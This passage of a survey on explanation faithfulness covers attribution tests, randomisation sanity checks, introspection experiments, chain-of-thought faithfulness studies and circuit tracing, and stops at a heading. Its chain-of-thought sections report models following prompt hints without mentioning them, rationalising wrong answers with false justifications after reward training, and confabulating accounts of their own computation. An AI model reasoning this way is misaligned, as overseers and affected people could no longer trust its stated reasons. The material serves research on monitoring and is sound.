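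Infidelity did better in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), which turns explanations into a predictor and tests it on new cases. Over 1,040 comparisons of four methods, this test's rankings had an average correlation of 0.433 with infidelity's and 0.452 with those of another measure, faithfulness correlation. The paper also estimates how close the model is to a simple sum of separate effects. This matters for a network like "both needed", where no three numbers can predict all eight scores, so a poor result may be due to the explanation's format rather than the method that produced it.

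Scores on any faithfulness measure need a reference point, such as the score for random attributions. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compares attribution rankings with measured sensitivity across sets of models that perform about equally well. Random attributions had a correlation of about 0. SHAP's correlation was 0.63 for models that predict Californian house prices, but only 0.29 for models that predict wine quality from eleven correlated chemical measurements. On the wine models, SHAP was clearly better than chance but often ranked the measurements wrongly.

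### Randomised networks

An explanation that stays the same when the network's weights change cannot be about what that network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) used this idea to test saliency maps, which mark the pixels that mattered to an image classifier. The researchers replaced the trained weights with random ones, either all at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or in a single layer, and compared the new maps with the originals. In the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, the gradient with respect to the inputs is (w₁, w₂), so an explanation based on the gradient changes when the weights do.

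A companion test retrains the network on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that guided backpropagation, which modifies gradients as they pass back through the network, and the related Guided Grad-CAM do not depend on the model's weights or training data, although both had done well on other measures. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified did respond to random weights. For integrated gradients, the correlation between the original and new saliency maps fell almost to zero as soon as the last layer was randomized.

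The outcome also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tasks with several objects in each picture, only one of which determines the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for the trained network clearly differed from its maps for a random one. Both it and plain backpropagation passed this version of the test. A failure on ordinary photographs may therefore reflect the photographs as well as the method.

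The program from the first section that compares an applicant with the average customer would fail this test because it never uses the network. SHAP would pass, because randomising the weights would almost always change its scores. But SHAP also gives identical scores for the three loan networks. Passing therefore shows only that an explanation depends on the weights, not that it is right.

### The dead salmon

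In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using methods standard at the time, they found places in its brain whose signal predicted the emotions in the pictures. The scanner had measured thousands of places, so some signals matched by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem and worse ones. It cites cases in which feature attribution and several methods that study internal values gave plausible results on networks with random weights. In its own demonstration, a version of the language model BERT with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal values, could still predict to some extent whether a sentence was positive or negative.

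The paper proposes a significance test. The researcher chooses a statistic T for how well an explanation fits. For attributions, T could be their correlation with the effects of real interventions. The researcher then computes T for the trained network and for B randomised copies:

p = (1 + number of copies with T at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

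Some apparently strong results failed the test. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the same layer in 100 randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The other layers can still contain grammatical information, because much of it is already present in the numbers that represent each word and survives a pass through random layers. A comparison with guessing therefore credits the trained layers with information that was in the input.

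Beating a random network is, as the paper says, a low bar. Its larger proposal is to treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. An explanation is then a simple model that has to answer a stated set of questions about the network, such as what the output would be after a certain intervention. Its error is

L(e) = average over questions q of D(true answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures the difference between two answers. People may choose their questions freely, but once they have fixed the questions, the permitted kinds of explanation and D, which explanation has the lowest error is a matter of fact.

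Several explanations can tie for the lowest error. In the paper's example, two hidden units, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. An explanation that mentions only A correctly predicts the output for each input, and so does one that mentions only B. The two are equally short, so preferring shorter explanations doesn't break the tie. Testing what happens when A is forced to 1 rules out the B-only explanation, because it wrongly predicts an output of 0 when the input is 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the A-only explanation in the same way, which leaves only the explanation that mentions both units.

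The loan example has the same structure. Asking what happens when only income is removed distinguishes the three networks, which the removal test for "income and debt" could not do. The impossibility theorems for attributions concern a more severe form of the problem.

Under the paper's proposal, researchers would report the remaining error, how much the explanation varies between data sets and random seeds, which randomised controls they used, and any rival explanations that fit equally well. Many of these checks take little computation, since some controls need at most one run of the network. Finding the right questions is harder. In the two-unit example we know which interventions distinguish the candidate explanations, but in a large network with many backups nobody knows this in advance. Researchers can also choose questions that favour the explanation they prefer, and the proposal only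 requires them to disclose the choice.

### Planted answers

A test is easier to interpret if the tester knows what the explanation should contain. Tan and colleagues train models on artificial data and then plant a misleading feature at test time. They want to detect what they call explanatory inversion, in which an explanation method works backwards from the output instead of reflecting how the inputs led to it. They write the attributions as a function of the input x and the model's output M(x). Inversion is greatest when the attributions do not respond to x, and least when they do not respond to M(x).

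The planted feature is

planted feature = ψ × M(x) + noise

where ψ sets how closely it follows the output. The model never saw this relationship in training, so a good explanation should give the feature no weight. Tan and colleagues used versions of this idea on three kinds of data:

- Tabular: six numbers, of which only two determine the target. The researchers made one of the other four follow the target.
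- Images: small pictures of a circle or a square. They added a bright pixel in the top-left corner of the squares.
- Text: sentences labelled by whether they contain "apple" or "banana". They inserted "peach" into 95% of the sentences that do.

The inversion score combines two quantities. The reliance score R is the average correlation between changes in a feature's attribution and changes in the output when the tester alters that feature. The faithfulness score F is the average effect of altering the features, weighted by their attributions. The formula is

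inversion = √[(R² + (1 − F)²) / 2]

Expressed as percentages, the scores for SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and occlusion were:

| Data | Without planted feature | With planted feature |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular | 21.8 to 27.6 | 38.2 to 44.7 |
| Images | 44.0 to 53.8 | 54.4 to 62.8 |
| Text (no occlusion) | 58.0 to 62.3 | 58.5 to 70.8 |

The score rose in every case, but by only half a point for LIME on text. When the target was the sum of two features, inversion fell to 2% or less, even with the planted feature.

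Tan and colleagues also propose a fix called Reproduce-by-Poking, which alters each feature slightly, in ways meant to leave the prediction unchanged, and shrinks any attribution that moves a lot. Their main reported result is an average reduction in inversion of 1.8%, which is the drop, in percentage points, in the extra inversion that planting causes. That extra inversion grew in 4 of the 15 combinations of model and method, and on tabular data it was still between 13 and 20 points after the fix. The total inversion score fell more, by about eight points on average without the planted feature.

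The meaning of these reductions is unclear because the paper contradicts itself about R. It says that a higher R indicates less inversion, but in its formula a higher R raises the inversion score. An appendix then redefines R as one minus the average correlation. When SHAP is applied to a model that adds up its inputs, raising one input changes that input's attribution and the output by the same amount, so the correlation is 1. R is therefore 1 under the main definition and 0 under the appendix's. The paper reports 0 for such models, which fits the appendix. But its proof that the fix lowers R relies on the claim that the fix lowers the correlation, which would raise R under the appendix's definition.

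F can also give a wrong attribution a higher faithfulness score than the correct one. It is a weighted average, so it is highest when all the weight is on the feature with the largest effect. In the "additive" loan network, the correct attributions of 3, 3 and 2 give an average effect of 2.75, while attributing the whole score to income gives 3.

The most serious problem is the assumption that the models ignore the planted feature. Occlusion, integrated gradients and standard Shapley sampling all assign zero importance to an input that a model ignores, so if they highlight the bright pixel, the network most likely reacted to it. The text classifier started from a pretrained language model, which may well treat "peach" much like "apple". In the tabular data, the planted column replaced an existing input, and training rarely sets a neural network's weights for such a column to exactly zero.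 Some of the measured inversion may therefore correctly describe how the models responded to an unfamiliar feature.

Running each model with and without the planted feature would show whether the feature had any effect. Experiments that plant hints in a language model's prompt can include this check, because the tester can see whether the hint changed the answer before reading the model's explanation.

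## Language models explaining their own answers

A language model can decide on a loan application and then explain the decision when asked. The same network produces both the decision and the explanation, unlike when a second model writes the rationale, but the explanation is still a separate output. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and runs the whole network again for each. When the bank asks "Why did you refuse?", the model continues a text that contains the application, the refusal and the question. It has learned from human writing which reasons people tend to give for refusing such applications, and it can produce those reasons even if somebody else wrote the refusal.

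The network keeps its internal values from earlier tokens and can use them later, so it could in principle report how it reached the first answer. Finding out whether it does requires experiments.

### Accuracy and a shared cause

According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026), a self-report counts as introspection only if it matches what the model does and arises from the process it describes.

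Suppose a language model refuses loans only to applicants with both low income and high debt, and states this rule when asked. The statement is accurate, but the model may have learned it from the bank's policy manual and learned the behaviour from examples of past decisions. Further training could then change the behaviour without changing the statement. Atkinson and colleagues use the term "correct confabulator" for a model that reports its behaviour accurately through a process unconnected to the one that produces the behaviour. Asking more questions would not expose such a model as long as its statements and decisions agree. A tester would have to change whatever drives the decision inside the network and check whether the report changes too.

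*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets a stricter standard for introspection. First, a model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. In an earlier experiment, models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own internal values, which looked like introspection. Singh and colleagues matched the models' accuracy with simple classifiers given only the input. Second, the model must represent its own states as states. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever internal activity passed a threshold could be accurate and causally connected to that activity, but Singh and colleagues would not count it as self-monitoring.

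The loan applicant doesn't need the second requirement to be met. If the same internal value led the model both to refuse the loan and to write "your debt is too high", the applicant has learned something true about the refusal, even if the model has no representation of itself.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, gives a wrong account of its own arithmetic. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the model adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One route through the network estimates the sum while a parallel route works out the last digit exactly, and the network then combines the two results. For example, if the estimate put the sum in the nineties, a last digit of 5 would leave only 95.

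When someone asks how it got 95, the model describes the method children learn at school: 6 and 9 make 15, so you write down the 5 and carry the 1, and then 3, 5 and the carried 1 make 9. The researchers had considered this method as a possible explanation of the model's arithmetic before they found the parallel routes.

The school method always gives the right sum, so the model's account predicts its answers whenever the model adds correctly. The account is behaviourally faithful for those sums but not mechanistically faithful, like the bubble-sort description of selection sort.

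Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to add inside the network without such guidance. If this is right, we should expect similar errors wherever a network's method differs from the one people describe. Other models also seem to have their own methods. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models that represent numbers as a helix, and propose in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that the models add by manipulating these helices.

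The addition case shows that a model can misdescribe how it reached an answer, but not how often this happens. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) present the case studies of Claude in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* as existence proofs. Their tracing method, which relies on a more readable replacement model, gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

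### Self-explanations compared with attribution methods

A larger study by Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, compared models' own reasons with the kinds of scoring methods that banks could use. The models did a data management task, deciding whether two records describe the same thing. One record might list a Nikon D850 camera with a full-frame sensor, and the other a Nikon D750.

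In a single reply, the model had to give its answer, a score for every field or word, and an edited pair of records that would reverse the answer. The prompt explained what the scores meant but not how to calculate them. Teofili and colleagues tested three language models on ten data sets with three kinds of prompt: a plain request, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and one with ten worked examples.

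Both parts of the explanation can be tested. If "D850" has the highest score, masking that word should affect the model's performance more than masking any other. If the model claims that changing "D850" to "D750" would produce a match, a tester can submit the edited pair and see whether the model calls it a match. The self-explanations were often unstable and only weakly faithful, and the scores agreed poorly with the evidence about which edits reverse an answer. When asked what procedure they had followed, different models gave largely inconsistent answers.

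Three post-hoc methods designed for this task were significantly more reliable. Like LIME, LEMON fits a surrogate model to the answers for altered records. CERTA copies values from other records into one of the pair until the answer flips, and counts how often each field was involved. MINUN searches for the shortest series of edits that flips the answer. Their advantage is not surprising, because all three query the model on altered records and the tests also use altered records. A model that explains itself in one reply has to predict how it would respond to such changes without trying them.

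The queries are expensive because each one is another call to a large model, so Teofili and colleagues built a hybrid, Ellmer, which begins its search with the features the model itself ranked highest. Ellmer nearly matched the quality of the post-hoc methods and cut the cost by up to a factor of ten. The models' own scores are apparently good enough to guide the search, though not reliable enough to use unchecked.

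Record matching may not be typical of other tasks. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* reports on self-consistency checks, such as testing whether a model can still make its prediction without the words it called important. The results depended on the model, the task and the kind of explanation.

### Models that report weights they have learned

Claude learned its method of addition during training, without anyone choosing it. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to make decisions using randomly chosen rules, so that the researchers would know what an accurate report should contain.

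They used 100 characters, each of whom makes one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos that differ in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute has a random weight between −100 and 100, and the character picks the option with the higher value:

value of an option = Σ wᵢ × aᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of attribute i and aᵢ is the option's rating on that attribute, rescaled so that square feet and years, say, are comparable. A Macbeth with a weight of −80 for ceiling height prefers low ceilings, which nobody could guess from common sense.

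The researchers trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without including the weights in the training data. The researchers then inferred the weights the models were using from the models' new choices. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The stated weights correlated with the weights in use at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini.

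Without this training, the models' stated weights had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the same targets, so the trained models were not just guessing what most people prefer. They could not have inferred the weights from their earlier choices either, because those choices were not in the conversation. But a correlation of 0.54 means that the stated weights account for only about 29% of the variation in the real ones, so a refusal letter based on such reports could easily put the reasons in the wrong order.

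Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, where the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The improvement carried over to 100 new characters, for whom the models relied on preferences they already had. The correlation for these characters rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. The best result that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

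These figures show that the reports were fairly accurate, but not that they came from the decision process. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training on the choices may also have given the model a tendency to state matching weights. Singh and colleagues, who say the experiment had strong controls, describe this possibility as stored self-knowledge rather than real-time monitoring. A model could use stored knowledge to tell an applicant how much weight it usually gives to debt, but this would be less helpful if something unusual had happened in the applicant's own case.

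### Looking for the shared cause

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of open models whose internal values they could examine. Models of every size learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, came to report its new preferences accurately. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters stated weights that were negatively correlated with the ones they used, and the researchers could not explain why.

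Even the largest model learned to apply the intended weights before it could accurately report the weights it was using. At an early checkpoint, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. At a later checkpoint, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although its training had never included reports.

The researchers suspected that the preferences had moved to a part of the network where its existing mechanisms for putting things into words could use them. They removed the effects of training from one group of layers at a time and found that the later version stored its preferences five or six layers earlier. They also trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a 14-billion-parameter model that normally reported badly, and its reports became much more accurate.

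They then built 32 pairs of models. Both models in each pair chose well on behalf of the same character, but only one reported its preferences accurately. For each model, the researchers used a form of integrated gradients to score how much each trained component contributed to the choices and, separately, to the reports. They compared the two sets of scores on a scale where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others.

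Attributions can mislead, so Atkinson and colleagues also intervened by switching on only the components that mattered most for one task and measuring how much of the training's effect on the other task came back. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover the same share of the effect. This is good evidence that their choices and reports had a common cause. But the two groups' scores overlap, so the method cannot certify an individual model, and a sum of five weighted attributes is much simpler than most decisions.

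### Which internal content Claude can report

A model may be able to report only what it stores in a particular place, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a candidate for that place in Claude. The researchers looked for internal patterns that make Claude more likely to say a particular word later. They call these patterns collectively the J-space, after the Jacobian, the mathematical tool they used to find them. At any moment the J-space contains a list of words, many of which may not appear in the text.

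In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was at the top of the list just before Claude answered, and Claude said soccer. When they replaced the pattern for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", Claude said rugby. Claude also uses such patterns to work out answers. When the prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the J-space contained "spider", and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. A report and a piece of reasoning could therefore depend on the same pattern.

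But the J-space can hold only a few dozen concepts at once, and more than nine tenths of the network's internal activity takes place outside it. When the researchers deleted its contents, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions roughly as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning almost completely failed. Claude probably has difficulty reporting the processing that survives the deletion.

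In one test, the researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Claude's answers about the text depended on different internal values from those it used to continue it.

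Something similar may explain the addition case. When Claude works out 3² − 2 silently, "nine" and then "seven" appear in the J-space, so Claude can hold the results of separate steps there. The routes that compute a sum's rough size and last digit may lie outside the J-space. The method would also have trouble finding them, because it detects only single-token concepts, and there is no single word for "a sum in the nineties".

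A model may also have access to a thought without knowing where it came from. Anthropic told Claude that a thought might have been injected and then added the pattern for "lightning", and Claude reported a thought about lightning. Singh and colleagues used four open models to examine an earlier experiment of this kind. They added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, and the models often mistook these for injections. Likewise, a model might report that it was thinking about "debt" while it read an application but be unable to tell whether debt had caused the refusal.

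### Reasoning written before the answer

Many language models write a chain of thought before they answer. This text can influence the answer, because the model processes it when producing each new token. But a model that writes its reasoning first may still have reached its conclusion before it started writing, as *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out. For example, the network can select "refuse" while it processes the application and then write an argument that ends in a refusal.

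The paper tests for this by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and asking for an answer at that point. If the answer after the first sentence is the same as the answer after the last, the later sentences probably had no influence on it. Such reasoning is post-hoc but may still be faithful, since a model could work out a proof internally and then write down the same proof. Conversely, reasoning that influences the answer may leave out something else that influenced it.

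*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that a model's answers stay the same with and without a chain of thought mostly on questions where the model has a strong initial belief. Unfaithful reasoning is more common where the initial belief is weak. If an answer does not depend on the chain of thought, the stated reasoning is therefore not necessarily unfaithful.

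The researchers who traced Claude's addition found both faithful and unfaithful reasoning. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Claude wrote out its steps, and the network contained features for the intermediate step of finding the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes described a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to that answer.

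### Hints that models follow but do not mention

Tracing every chain of thought in this way would take too long, so most studies test behaviour. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that when a bias in the prompt influences a model's answer, the model can write convincing reasoning that doesn't mention the bias. In 2025, Anthropic used the same approach to test two models that write long chains of thought, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1.

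The researchers added a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. They first checked that the hints influenced the answers, then searched the chain of thought for any mention of them. Averaged over all types of hint, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. For a group of more worrying prompts, including one that announced unauthorised access to the correct answer, Claude mentioned the hint 41% of the time and R1 19%. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average substantially longer, so the models were not omitting it to save space.

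Training Claude to make better use of its chain of thought on hard mathematics and coding problems helped only a little. It mentioned the hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do so in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Often they rationalised the wrong answer instead, writing a false justification for it. In Anthropic's illustration, a question about what increases the risk of cancer comes with a hint pointing to fish, and the model writes a long argument that fish is correct.

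In the main experiment, the rest of a model's reasoning can be true even if it leaves out the hint. The professor's opinion may have decided between two answers that the model had other reasons to consider. The questions were also easy enough for the models to answer without a chain of thought, so they had little need to write down what they were relying on.

These models are now old. Newer ones still follow such hints, though less readily when the hint is wrong. Many developers now show users only a summary of the chain of thought, so the chain of thought may mention a hint that the summary leaves out.

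### Reversed comparisons

Models can also contradict themselves when nobody has planted a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", each in a separate conversation. They removed pairs where the same answer could be right for both questions.

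One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In one of these, it argued that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents. Either argument might seem plausible on its own, but comparing the hemispheres again would have given the answer yes to the second question.

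The researchers used 4,834 such pairs and collected ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to the whole group of similar questions leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 percentage points.
- It did worse on the question whose correct answer went against that lean.

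For example, a model that leans towards no might correctly answer no to one question all ten times, then answer the reversed question incorrectly with no five times and correctly with yes five times. That pair would barely meet the first condition.

By this count, 13.49% of the pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate, 0.04% (two pairs), when it could write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. Its rate was slightly higher with a limit of 64,000 tokens. With more room, it invented reasons for answering yes or no to some questions that it had previously declined to answer for lack of information.

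The wording of a question might affect which facts a model recalls, so some contradictions could come from reasoning correctly from different facts rather than from rationalisation. Arcuschin and colleagues think this explanation is less likely, because the models often changed a fact, such as a film's release date, in whichever direction supported their usual answer. The researchers could also partly detect the lean towards yes or no in the models' internal values before the reasoning began. They describe their measure as a test of behaviour, which a model can pass even if its reasoning does not match its internal computation.

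### Reading the answer before the reasoning begins

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for a model's answer in its internal values. They gave five small open models four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a statement contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether a social interaction is acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They ended each prompt with "Let's think step by step:" and recorded the internal values at the final colon, before the model had written any reasoning.

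From 500 training questions of each kind, they calculated the difference between two averages:

w = average values before a "yes" − average values before a "no"

They scored each new question by how closely the values at the colon pointed in the direction of w. They summarised the results as an AUC, the probability that a question the model will answer with "yes" gets a higher score than one it will answer with "no". Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was above 0.98 for all five models on anachronisms and social questions, and between 0.81 and 0.96 on sport. On logic it was only 0.69 to 0.88.

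A high AUC does not prove that the model has already decided. The probe could be responding to features of the question that correlate with the answer, just as probes on randomised networks can pick up the sentiment of a film review. Cox and colleagues therefore added multiples of w to the internal values while the model wrote. This often reversed the answer, and did so more often than equally large changes in random directions.

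The reasoning changed to fit the new answer in two ways. Sometimes the model stated a false premise. For example, one model that was pushed towards "yes" on a question about the footballer Lionel Messi wrote that Messi is a basketball player and gave the wrong answer. In other cases the premises were still true but the conclusion did not follow from them. These cases are particularly informative because the written argument cannot have led to the answer.

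The researchers added w at every token, including the ones that stated the answer, so part of the effect may have come from influencing the answer word directly. They also tried the procedure on one model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. The probe predicted this model's answers with some success, but adding w rarely changed them. The results for small models may therefore not apply to the models that rely most heavily on a chain of thought.

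### Why the rates are not comparable

It is tempting to rank models or methods by these figures, but each measures something different:

| Study | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, hints | 25% and 39% | How often the reasoning mentions a hint that influenced the answer |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | 0.04% to 13.49% | How many question pairs show a strong, one-sided contradiction |
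| Cox and colleagues | AUC of 0.69 to 1.00 | How well internal values predict the answer before the reasoning |
| Plunkett and colleagues | Correlations of 0.50 to 0.75 | How closely stated weights match the weights in use |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is in both of the first two rows, left out the hint in three quarters of the cases that counted but contradicted itself on only two of 4,834 question pairs. The hint experiment counts only answers that a known influence affected, whereas the comparison study counts all its question pairs, including many where the model could answer from facts it had learned and had nothing to leave out. The comparison study also misses any influence that does not produce a large difference between the two questions. The 0.04% rate therefore does not show that the reasoning on the remaining pairs was faithful.

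The hint figures also depend on other choices. A hint towards the correct answer can count only if the model first got the question wrong, but models sometimes correct such mistakes on a second attempt without help. The researcher may then record an unused hint as one the model used but did not mention. Judges can also disagree about whether a given text mentions the hint.

### When the text carries the computation

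A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces the next token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can start from that result when it computes later tokens. To solve a problem that needs more steps than it can perform for a single token, the model must therefore put part of the computation into the text.

Cox and colleagues' results on logic questions fit this account. A chain of thought raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B, one of the larger models they tested, from 65.4% to 89.6% on logic questions but lowered it slightly on social questions, from 89.8% to 88.6%. In general, the more the reasoning helped on a task, the less well the model's internal values predicted its answer before the reasoning began.

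Cox and colleagues also edited the reasoning directly. When they replaced it with three dots, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The largest exception was Gemma 2 9B on sport, where it changed in 52%. When they inserted a mistake that implied the opposite answer, every model changed its answer to more than half of the anachronism questions, even though reasoning had helped accuracy least on that task. A model can evidently follow its written reasoning without needing it. A bank could run the same kind of test on a refused application by editing the sentence about debt in the chain of thought and letting the model continue. If the refusal reverses, the text had some influence on it, though factors the text does not mention may have too.

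Anthropic suggests that on harder tasks a model might have to mention its real reasons. The evidence so far is mixed. In the hint experiment, models mentioned the hint less often on difficult questions. Arcuschin and colleagues also found models using a clearly illogical step to solve hard mathematics problems and presenting it as sound. The same models classified the step as illogical when the researchers showed it to them in a separate conversation.

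## Reconstructing a network's internal steps

Researchers can examine and change the values inside a language model instead of relying on what it writes about itself. But those values are so hard to interpret that a leading method, circuit tracing, first trains a second network to imitate parts of the original and then describes the imitation's steps. The result is still a reconstruction, though researchers can check it against the original more closely than they can check a list of top factors.

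### Training the replacement

A typical language model processes each token in a series of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information from one token's position to another. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, computes new values at a single position, using hidden units like those in the loan networks. Both parts add their results to a running list of numbers, which later layers take as input. A single hidden unit often responds to several unrelated concepts, probably because the network represents more concepts than it has units.

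A transcoder is a network that predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, using its own hidden units, called features. It has many features, but its training penalises having many active at once. Researchers hope that each active feature will stand for something a person can name, such as "Texas". *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) applied transcoders to models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

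Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Its training minimises

loss = Σ (predicted MLP output − actual MLP output)² + λ × Σ tanh(c × w × a)

The first sum covers the layers and the second covers the features. A feature's activation is a, the overall size of its output weights across the layers is w, and λ and c are settings. Because tanh levels off at 1, the second sum comes close to counting the active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of which were active for an average token. It still did not reproduce part of what the MLPs computed, with a normalised error of 21.7%.

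The replacement model uses the transcoder's predictions in place of the real MLP outputs. In a test that left out easy prompts, the best replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The two studies used different models and prompts, so the figures do not show how much the method has improved.

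### Drawing the graph for one prompt

To explain a particular answer, the researchers adapt the replacement model to a single prompt. They fix its attention patterns at the values they had in the original network and add a correction to each MLP output for the transcoder's error there. The adapted model then gives exactly the same output as the original because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, the corrections absorb everything the transcoder failed to capture. The exact match is therefore no evidence that the features are right.

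In the adapted model, one feature's direct influence on another is a simple product:

influence = activation of the earlier feature × weight connecting it to the later one

The influences on a feature add up to its total input. An attribution graph shows them as lines between nodes, which are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the corrections and the possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of lines, so a program keeps only the parts that most affect the output. With the default settings, this removes about nine tenths of the nodes and lowers the explained share of the behaviour by about 20%. People then name the remaining features by looking at the texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand. The finished diagram also shows only the top factors, but these factors are internal steps.

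For example, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the model answered "Austin". This two-step path was only a hypothesis about the original network, so the researchers tested it there. When they replaced the "Texas" feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

### What the intervention confirms

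The Sacramento answer is good evidence that the original network internally represents the US state in question and that its answer depends on that representation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that this check is partly independent of the transcoder. The features come from the transcoder, but the original network produces the answer, so if the transcoder misrepresented the computation, the effects it predicted would tend not to appear.

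The check is weaker evidence about the rest of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once, tried different ranges of layers and kept the range with the largest effect. They also held the attention patterns fixed. In a broader test, they switched off one feature in the original network and measured the effect on another. The sizes of these effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influences in the graph. But when they made the same change in the adapted model and in the original, the results were similar one layer later and diverged increasingly after that. The graphs may therefore identify the main steps correctly but get many of the details wrong.

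Some steps don't appear in the graph. Given a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. That step happened in the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. If a model refused a loan, a graph might similarly trace the refusal to the word "debt" without showing why the model attended to that word.

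A graph also shows only active features, although an inactive one can be decisive. Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. The researchers found them by comparing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about a made-up "Michael Batkin". To explain why the model invented an answer, we would need to know why those features were off. When a request for malware was written in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were corrections, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from.

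Neuronpedia reports that several other groups re-implemented the method and reproduced many of the original findings. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied it to how GPT-2 compares numbers. The results support the method's ability to find interesting structure, but also hint that different transcoders may break a mechanism down differently. Such replications make a simple mistake less likely, but they would all share any bias built into the transcoders' training.

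### Olah's toy model

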